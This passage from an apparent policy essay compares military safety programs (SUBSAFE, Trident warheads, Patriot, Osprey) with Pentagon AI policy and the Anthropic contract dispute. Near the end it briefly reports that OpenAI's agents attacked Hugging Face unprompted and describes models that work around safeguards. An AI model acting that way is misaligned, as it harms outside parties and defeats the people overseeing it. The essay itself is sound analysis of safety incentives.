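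Officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will implement the internal controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committee review their compliance by the same day. An INPO inspection takes five or six weeks, even though INPO has decades of experience. An auditor that starts at the end of December will have about a month before the first review, so the board members are unlikely to have a full audit by then.

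The Accord differs most from INPO in who learns the results. An AI company's auditor reports to that company's board, while INPO told the head of every utility how every plant had done. The signatories could share grades at their regular meetings, but nothing requires them to. They have also agreed to hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

Nobody can punish a company that ignores a bad audit, either. The utilities' insurer could raise premiums or withdraw cover, but insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. Nvidia might come closest, since several of the other signatories depend on its chips, but the Accord doesn't call for it to refuse to supply anyone. A joint refusal to supply a careless rival could also break competition law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that even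 the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

Some states are beginning to provide legal backing. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. That process could supply the definition of independence that the Accord lacks. The Accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

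A federal task force that Trump announced on October 4 has 120 days to report on AI's risks. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force may consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would give AI something like aviation's shared record of near misses, provided companies could report faults without the reports being used against them in lawsuits.

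The task force's leader, Jay Clayton, has pointed to the risk-management models of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples to follow. The Commission has also tried a voluntary program, which it started in 2004 to let large investment banks assess their own risks. Its chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to see how much they could lose if house prices fell.

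## Why armed forces pay for safety and when they trade it away

Armed forces have a more direct reason than companies to pay for safety, because a faulty weapon can kill the people who use it. It can also fail in battle or start a war that nobody ordered. Armed forces don't face the commercial risks that companies do, such as losing customers, a falling share price or bankruptcy.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applies this reasoning to weapons that would choose their own targets. The danger of such a weapon depends on how much damage it could do before somebody corrects it. If it waits for approval before each shot, the operator can stop it after the first mistake. If it doesn't wait, it could keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software might do so at the same time. Scharre calls this mass fratricide,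 and even a commander who cared nothing about civilians would want to prevent it.

Scharre doesn't conclude that armies will always keep a person in control, because waiting for that person can also do harm. An air-defense crew that takes too long may die, which is a far worse loss than the sales a company misses by spending too long on safety. An enemy can therefore make caution more dangerous than carelessness, as in the earlier example of leaders who accept a 10% risk of losing control of AI to avoid losing a war.

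Armed forces face little legal risk from the people they hurt by accident. The law bans claims over combat, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that service members also cannot sue the government for injuries they suffer in the course of their duties. In 1988 the court extended some protection to weapons makers, provided they follow specifications the government has approved and disclose the dangers they know about. Congress can still cancel a dangerous weapon, but secrecy may keep it from learning of the danger.

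### Submarines after the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, is probably the best evidence that an armed force will protect its own people without outside pressure. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows exactly why it sank, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

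The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, which suggested more than 400 bad joints in all. At least one of them probably burst. Salt spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

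The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The program covers only the parts that keep a submarine watertight and bring it back to the surface in an emergency. For those parts, the Navy requires written evidence that the design, materials, workmanship and tests all meet its standards, and it doesn't accept even a perfect weld without a record. Workers sign for what they have done, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine.

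Three offices share control of SUBSAFE. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, but only a separate group of engineers can approve an exception to a technical standard. A third office, independent of the other two, audits the work. NASA's safety staff did not have this kind of independence.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. It has lost only one since, and NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, confirms that no certified submarine has ever sunk. This comparison somewhat overstates the program's effect, because many of the submarines lost earlier were primitive. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three, or about one every six years. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now. Better technology surely helped prevent those losses, but SUBSAFE very likely did too.

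The Navy's SUBSAFE program mainly protects submarine crews. In February 2001, the submarine Greeneville demonstrated an emergency ascent for civilian guests and came up beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship, killing nine people. The equipment SUBSAFE is supposed to maintain had worked. The Navy had a stronger interest in making sure its submarines could surface than in making sure they didn't hit other ships.

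Even this program grew complacent after it succeeded. In the mid-1980s, the Navy's auditors and a group of senior experts found that people had become lax about some of the requirements. Sullivan says they had begun to treat the standards as "goals". The Navy had already set up an independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger the next year made their review more urgent. Everyone who works on the program now has annual training, which includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

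### Why the Scorpion doesn't count

The Navy has lost one submarine since 1963, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. The Navy doesn't count the loss against SUBSAFE because it had never certified the submarine. Sullivan adds that, based on the evidence, the program would not have prevented the loss.

Bradley (1999) is much less forgiving in *Submiss*, an article that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had printed in the Congressional Record. In 1966, three years after the Thresher sank, the Navy chose the Scorpion to test a new kind of overhaul with shorter, cheaper shipyard visits. According to a confidential memorandum, the Navy was putting off SUBSAFE work to keep submarines at sea and free the shipyards to build new ones. The Navy was competing with the Soviet Union while fighting in Vietnam.

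A normal submarine overhaul took almost two years and cost more than $20 million, but the Scorpion's took eight months and cost $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for its reactor. The submarine left for its last voyage without a working emergency system for blowing water out of its tanks and with 109 outstanding repair requests. The Navy didn't expect to certify it fully until 1974.

The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that the missing safety work had nothing to do with the submarine's loss. A 1970 study, which the Navy kept secret until 1998, identified a battery accident as the most likely cause. Bradley suspects that flooding came first and that a better-maintained submarine might have survived it. The cause is still officially unknown.

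The Scorpion counts when judging whether self-interest was enough to keep the Navy paying for SUBSAFE's standards, though it is fair to leave it out when judging whether the standards work. The Navy knew from the Thresher how dangerous neglect could be and had designed a remedy, but postponed it because it needed submarines at sea. After the Scorpion sank, the Navy quietly dropped the cheaper overhauls.

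### The explosive in the Trident warhead

A nuclear warhead uses ordinary explosives to compress its plutonium core and start the nuclear reaction. Even without a nuclear explosion, an accidental detonation of these explosives can scatter plutonium dust that causes cancer in people who breathe it in. American laboratories therefore developed an "insensitive" explosive that is much harder to set off. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate the conventional kind, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But it has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so it makes a warhead larger and heavier.

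In 1983, officials chose the conventional explosive for the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell examined the decision in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The Navy wanted each missile to carry eight W88s to its maximum range. With the safer explosive, it would have had to give up one of three things:

- perhaps 10% of the missile's range;
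- one of the eight warheads;
- a modest part of each warhead's explosive power.

The Navy made a similar choice about the missile's fuel. The warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage motor, which uses a propellant that can detonate. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The panel worried that an accident while loading a missile into a submarine could detonate the motor, and that fragments from the motor might set off the warheads, spreading plutonium or possibly causing a nuclear explosion.

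The Navy had a serious argument for putting range first. A shorter-range missile leaves its submarine less ocean to hide in, so the crew's survival depended on range as well as on the safety of the explosive. Officials also judged the benefit of the safer explosive almost insignificant, because the Navy handled and deployed its missiles in isolated places. By 1990, however, more realistic computer simulations had shown that some American warheads were more dangerous than designers had believed.

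People living near the base at Kings Bay, Georgia, would bear much of the harm from a Trident accident. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety* estimates that a worst-case release there, with the wind blowing toward Jacksonville, would eventually cause between 5 and 3,300 cancer deaths. Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, found that making Trident safer would cost several billion dollars but have little effect on military operations, especially if an arms treaty reduced the number of warheads on each missile.

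These figures don't show that the Navy was wrong. If each death is valued at $10 million, the highest estimate is $33 billion of harm, plus at least half a billion to clean up the plutonium. Spending $3 billion to prevent such an accident would then be worthwhile only if there were at least a 9% chance of one over the missile's life. At the lowest estimate, it would never be worthwhile. The case for the safer design therefore depends heavily on the risk of a nuclear explosion, which would do far more damage, and on how much cheaper the change would have been in 1983, before the Navy built the missiles.

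The Navy's stake in preventing an accident also depended on politics. According to Stanford University News Service, Harvey and Michalowski wrote that the Trident program would have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War but very likely would not survive one after the Cold War ended. When the public feared the Soviet Union more, the Navy had less to lose from an accident and more to lose from a shorter missile range.

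The choice to use conventional explosive in the W88 warhead has lasted much longer than the reasons for it. According to Physics Today, each missile now carries four or five warheads, which leaves room for insensitive explosive, the safer but bulkier kind. But when NNSA, the agency that builds American warheads, finished upgrading the W88, it refreshed the conventional explosive instead of switching (NNSA, 2025). The Washington Times (2024) reported that a new warhead, the W93, will use insensitive explosive. NNSA expects to finish the first one in the early to mid-2030s, about 50 years after the original choice.

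### Who could object to an unsafe warhead

The Drell panel found that the problem went beyond one warhead. Official policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so designers settled the military requirements first and then made the weapon as safe as those requirements allowed. In 1972 engineers had developed a better system for preventing accidental detonation, which the panel called relatively simple and inexpensive, but at the start of 1990 only about half of American nuclear weapons had it.

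The Air Force kept the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, on bombers ready for immediate takeoff despite warnings since 1974 that a fire on a bomber carrying it could spread plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missile removed from those bombers in June 1990, after the danger became public. A few weeks earlier, he had defended the W88 warhead as safe when properly deployed (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

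The panel thought the review system discouraged objections. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups that examined its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired another safety committee that included two-star officers. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest. It wanted dedicated teams to look for faults in each weapon and take their objections directly to the secretaries of defense and energy if necessary.

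But the panel also praised how carefully the services handled nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. After two crashes spread plutonium, the Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in 1968, and no weapon had spread plutonium since. The services were often careful with the weapons they had, even when they were slow to replace them with safer ones.

### Near misses and reliable crews

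A record without a catastrophe can also be partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the history of American nuclear forces for accidents that had almost been much worse. One happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

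During the Cuban missile crisis, a system meant to protect the bases almost sent nuclear-armed aircraft into the air. Sagan used cases like this to test two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to react. The other theory holds that some organizations avoid accidents through constant training, backup systems and a willingness to learn from mistakes. Sagan expected nuclear forces to support the second theory because they had so much reason to be careful, but he found that the first explained the evidence better. Officers often had an interest in hiding mistakes or blaming them on someone junior, which kept the organization from learning.

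Researchers who favor the second theory point to the crews of aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, who work with dangerous equipment and seldom have serious accidents. The Navy has operated reactors at sea since 1955 without a meltdown. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* attributes this record to a culture of safety. Bowman ran the reactor program, so he was hardly neutral, but a meltdown would have been difficult to hide.

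In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) suggests one reason the two sides see such different militaries. He notes that in many of the operations researchers cite as reliable, such as flying outside combat, safety did not compete with other goals. A reactor that melts down is no use in a war, so the Navy gives up little fighting power by being careful with it. A safer warhead, however, means a shorter range or fewer targets. The same service can therefore be excellent at safety when it gives up little fighting power and poor at it when it must give up more.

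### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

In February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a software timing error caused a Patriot air-defense battery to fail to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The error grew worse the longer the system ran. Specialists knew about it and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

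In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and targeted friendly aircraft. On March 23, one shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

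A crew that cares only about lives on its own side may still be right to fire at a target that is probably friendly. Suppose a target is either a missile that would kill 28 soldiers, as at Dhahran, or a friendly jet with two people on board. If there is a 10% chance that it is a missile, holding fire will lose 2.8 lives on average and firing will lose 1.8. Firing loses fewer lives on average whenever the chance of a missile is above about 7%. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, so it needed better information more than a reason to be careful.

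According to Ding, Scharre sees the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents. The second fits that description best, because radars operating close together had created false missile tracks. But Scharre also notes that testing had already shown a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile aimed at its radar. The Army had neither fixed this problem nor taught its crews about it. A Defense Department panel that reviewed the Patriot's trouble telling friend from enemy was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed a solution through.

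### How armies buy software

Ding argues that the people who use military software have little influence over it until it is almost finished. The Defense Department has traditionally bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the crews who will depend on it test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to one study of military aviation accidents that Ding cites, developers make 70% to 90% of the decisions that affect safety while still working out the concept.

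Contractors can cause accidents in three ways. They design displays that are hard to read in combat. They fail to foresee how crews will use the system, as happened with the Dhahran error. They also leave known faults in place because it is too late to correct them, as with the unfixed Patriot faults.

The first contributed to the worst accident Ding examines. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the plane as it climbed, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. The display showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to work that out by comparing readings during a battle.

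In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam, argued for a display that would show changes in altitude, but his boss refused. Jaffe recalled that the Navy came for only a few hours to discuss RCA's written specifications. The official investigation of the shootdown mentioned the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and 10 sailors died. The crew was confused about which station was controlling the ship. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the ship's touch screens made mistakes more likely. The Navy had modernized the controls without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. When the Navy later surveyed ships' crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

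The captain had been running the navigation system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he didn't understand all its automatic functions. The crew was also badly trained and exhausted, so better software might not have prevented the collision. But the Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers and kept the contractor, Northrop Grumman, to work on a simpler design.

Anderson's explanation of insecure software applies here too. The sailors had the strongest interest in good controls, but the contractor and the procurement officials made the decisions. Ding adds that established contractors have little incentive to abandon the waterfall method, because switching might let competitors win the work. A military can therefore care a great deal about its people and still buy software that endangers them.

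Ding contrasts these failures with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US military planned 2,627 flights with software from Kessel Run, the Air Force's own development team. Kessel Run had built the software through repeated trials with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours while liaison officers told them what users needed.

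This is encouraging, but it is one success in one operation, where a mistake would have stranded a plane rather than shot one down. The accidents Ding studied are all American, and he selected them because they were accidents, so they can't show how often the waterfall method produces safe software. He also doubts that continual changes suit nuclear command systems. Still, his remedy is attractive because it gives the people who already care about safety a say while the design can still change, so it doesn't rely on armed forces caring more.

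### Aircraft that wait years for repairs

Military aviation is a test of whether an armed force will keep paying for safety. In 2020 the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress had set up after a series of crashes, reported that accidents outside combat had killed 224 people, destroyed 186 aircraft and cost $11.6 billion since 2013. The services bore most of these losses themselves, so their failure to prevent the accidents can't be explained by the losses falling mainly on others.

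The commission blamed unpredictable budgets, too few flying hours, inexperienced mechanics and a relentless pace of operations. Congress often fails to pass a budget on time, which makes it hard to plan training or order spare parts. Commanders with too few working aircraft must still carry out their missions, and each mission leaves less time for practice and repairs.

The V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, has had four fatal accidents since 2022. They killed 20 people. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, found that serious accidents had become much more common. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, gave Congress the figures, in accidents per 100,000 flight hours:

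| Service | Fiscal years 2015–2022 | Fiscal years 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| Air Force | 50.6 | 88.7 |

The Air Force has only 52 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its accident rate a lot. The backlog of known faults is harder to attribute to chance. In June 2025 the program had 28 unresolved risks specific to the Osprey's parts and systems, and half had been open for about nine years or more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a Navy review found the Osprey had the second-highest number of potentially catastrophic risks of any naval aircraft. On average, these had gone unresolved for more than ten years.

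Officials told GAO that some Osprey repairs were difficult to engineer, that funding priorities kept shifting and that the services did not always agree on who would pay. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly the aircraft, so each gets only part of the benefit of a repair that all of them need. They also failed to share warnings. Before an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people, the program office had assessed the gearbox's risks but had not passed on its findings.

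Human error in operating the aircraft accounted for 138 of the 242 causes that investigators listed for serious accidents, compared with 73 for failures of parts and systems. Squadrons told the program office that they were short of skilled mechanics and experienced crews. The office considered these shortages outside its responsibility because each service manages its own people, so it did not analyze them or plan a response.

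Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that GAO treats the Osprey unfairly. Laird says its long-term safety record is about average for American military aircraft, and that accident rates are rising across several fleets because of poor funding, weaker training and strain on maintenance. But GAO found that in five of nine years, the Air Force's version had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 types of Air Force aircraft. If Laird is right, the Osprey is less unusual than GAO suggests, and the problem of keeping up safety spending is larger.

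The Navy restricted the operations of the Scorpion's successors until they met SUBSAFE's standards, but it let the Osprey fly with known faults while officials looked for money to fix them. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, said in December that the aircraft was still safe to fly under established controls and that the services were carrying out the 32 recommendations from its review. The Defense Department agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026.

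## Military AI between reliability and speed

In 2012 the Pentagon wrote safety rules for autonomous weapons, although no law or treaty required it to. Since then it has paid for research on dependable AI, but it has also cut back the office that oversees its weapons tests and tried to blacklist an AI company that wanted to limit how the armed forces used its model.

### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

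The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that last rewrote the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 armed forces have used them since the 1980s. One example is the Phalanx gun on warships, which can shoot down incoming missiles by itself when there are too many for the crew to handle.

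That policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must also test the weapon's hardware and software, train its operators to understand the limits of its autonomy, and give them controls they can readily understand. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could have benefited from that training. Senior officials must approve a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt.

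The senior review may have stopped very little. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and deadly enough to qualify, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that were. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to a summary of the law in the AGORA database.

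On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to rewrite the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and their allies by shortening testing or limiting commanders' judgment.

Specialists disagree about whether the president's memorandum favors caution or speed. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) notes its demand for rigorous testing, which earlier Trump administration guidance lacked. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The text supports both readings, since it gave officials 120 days both to start buying the newest models faster and to draft standard methods for testing them. How careful the Pentagon becomes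 will depend on whether it has enough people to apply those methods.

### Research on dependable AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-term research, has worked on dependable AI for years. In 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, a program to find ways of checking machines that keep learning after engineers have tested them. Another program followed in 2019 and developed defenses against tricks such as stickers that make an AI system misread a stop sign. More recent projects look for mathematical ways to predict when a model will succeed, and train teams to attack battlefield AI before an enemy does.

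In 2023 a DARPA program had AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. It could work this fast partly because safety pilots sat in the cockpit, ready to take over. Without them, each change would have needed much more checking on the ground.

Most military research on AI reliability protects the armed force that pays for it. An enemy will look for ways to fool a targeting system, such as with a sticker, and a pilot won't rely on software that might fly the aircraft into the ground.

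### Fewer people to check the tests

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it didn't trust the military services to judge their own weapons. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office later regained some of its staff.

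The office oversaw 173 weapons programs in 2025. At full authorized strength, it had one civilian position for every 1.4 programs. With only 30 civilian positions, it would have had one for every six programs, even counting administrative staff. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining officers had to take on more programs than they could handle, or programs outside their expertise, and they warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. The savings are 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion Trump requested for defense in 2027. If better testing prevented even a few serious accidents a year, the cut would cost the Pentagon more than it saved.

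GAO also asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects whether they followed its 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but most of the teams had begun to apply the guidelines. They wanted more help from experts, but the division that could provide it was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of the positions by February 2026.

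The people who want the weapons could also gain more control over testing them. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. A Senate committee's defense bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The panel that examined the Trident warhead in 1990 objected to this kind of arrangement, in which the service that wants a weapon also leads its safety review. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that by early December the plan faced resistance from the head of the House Armed Services Committee.

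### The case for moving fast

In an AI strategy memorandum signed on January 9, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). He made a similar comparison in a speech a few days later. The memorandum doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk.

Several of Hegseth's orders put this judgment into practice. They call for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. They also tell officials to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, including some in testing and certification, and a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy, and later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.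 The memorandum sets no measure of accidents or reliability, whereas BP's bonus formula gave safety a tenth of the weight, although it measured the wrong kind of safety.

Hegseth has a good argument when troops are already under attack. Suppose a new system for shooting down drones would save 10 soldiers a month, but has a 5% chance of containing a fault that will eventually kill 40 of the army's own soldiers, in training or in battle. A month of testing would find the fault. Testing would save two lives on average, but 10 soldiers would die because of the delay, so the army should deploy the system at once. In peacetime, with a 1% chance that war breaks out during that month, the delay would lead to only 0.1 deaths on average, so the army should test first. The same risk of a fault can therefore be worth taking in war but not in peacetime, which is a reason not to apply one rule to the whole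 department.

Hegseth's later memorandum on defenses against drones comes closer to this reasoning. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services must still test a system first, but to save time they may not repeat a safety review of it for the same use unless something important has changed. Approvers may also speed up the process by giving temporary permission when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

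The January strategy also calls for feedback from users "within days not years", which is close to what Ding recommended after studying failures of military software. But one of its projects would use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A fault in such a system might kill the first users who encounter it before they can report it.

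### A race that people believe in

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the word "race" that Hegseth used. By one standard definition, an arms race requires two rivals to raise their military spending by more than 10% a year, instead of the usual 4% or 5%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, only 0.7% of its budget.

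American military spending now looks more like a race. Trump's $1.5 trillion request for 2027 would increase the defense budget by about 50% if Congress approves it. But most of the money isn't for AI, and China's official defense budget has been growing by about 7% a year.

Scharre's larger concern was that countries would cut corners on testing because they *believed* they were in a race. The Osprey's developers had cut corners without AI or a close rival. Under schedule pressure, they ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own turbulent air and loses lift. In April 2000, an Osprey crashed in that condition, killing 19 people. The program's manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

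Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology, but Scharre doesn't think this protects them, because a program can waste years on paperwork and still rush its tests. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Belief in a race can also change what people want machines to do. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the new text, the Pentagon foresees AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says American forces may need completely autonomous systems because of the speed of war and adversaries' progress. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational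 decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

If Chinese officers read the same doctrine, they have a reason to automate too. Scharre therefore advised American officials to stop talking about an AI arms race and to invest visibly in testing, because rivals are more likely to believe the United States is being cautious if they see it spending money on caution. Hegseth, by contrast, uses the phrase "AI arms race" in his strategy and promises to push updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

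### How safe a weapon has to be

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of a race has also lowered the standard of safety. They recall that the United States set limits on the risk from technologies such as nuclear power largely through democratic debate among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Engineers measured the risk and had to show that a system stayed below the limit. The researchers mainly object that AI companies now set their own risk limits, even where lives depend on them. The companies also test general models for broad abilities and dangerous tendencies rather than for a particular use, so these tests can't show that a model is fit to choose targets, any more than a general test of "vehicles" could show that an airliner is fit to fly.

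The strictest of four widely used safety levels allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To be 95% confident that a system meets this level, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. If the Pentagon replaces the model every 30 days, testers would have to run 1,000 trials a day and start again with each new model. The lowest level allows one failure in 10, which takes only about 30 trials to show. Simulations could provide 30,000 trials cheaply, if they resembled a battlefield closely enough.

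Khlaaf and Myers West say that this erosion of standards endangers the armed forces themselves, so they too appeal to military self-interest. Their criticism of AI companies goes too far in treating a model's ability to cause harm on its own initiative as speculative. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Traditional engineering deals well with parts that break but has less experience with parts that work around safeguards, so a military that buys frontier models needs to test for both.

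### The dispute with Anthropic

Under the January strategy, officials were to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but the company's contract terms prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, both of which were lawful or possibly lawful uses. When Anthropic refused to drop those terms in February 2026, Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Klare says this essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude.

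Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company illegally for criticizing it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The dispute was still in court in September, according to Klare.

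Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mostly because it considered today's models too unreliable to run them, and said that using them would put troops and civilians at risk. Horowitz told Schneider that this was probably correct, and that the Pentagon was not using large language models in such weapons or, as far as he knew, asking to. He said that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, and he thought any such weapon would struggle to pass the Pentagon's own review.

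If Horowitz is right, the two sides largely agreed about what the model could safely do. They were arguing over a request the Pentagon might make one day, and over who would decide how to answer it. Anthropic wanted its own judgment written into the contract. Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for how it used AI.

Reliability has even less to do with objections to surveillance, since a system that watches people without mistakes is more threatening than one that often fails. Schneider, the interviewer, suspects that surveillance was the harder disagreement, because the two sides could have found a technical compromise on weapons. For instance, a company can provide its model only through the cloud, which prevents the model from controlling an autonomous weapon that has to keep working after it loses its data link. Horowitz considered this distinction between cloud-based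 models and autonomous weapons reasonable for now.

The president's June memorandum settled the question of authority in the government's favor, at least for future contracts. It requires that AI systems be controllable and that suppliers get the government's approval before disabling or materially changing a system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Commanders have good reason to want this restriction, because a supplier that can switch off a model could do so during a battle.

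The dispute also shows a difficulty with alignment, because the developer and the user intended different things. A military will pay for a model that obeys *it*, and may treat a safeguard the developer considers essential as a defect.

### China's interest in control

American officials often assume China is less careful. Trump's June memorandum says competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and Scharre also thinks China and Russia worry less about safety and ethics. These are American judgments of a rival, and Chinese sources give a more mixed picture.

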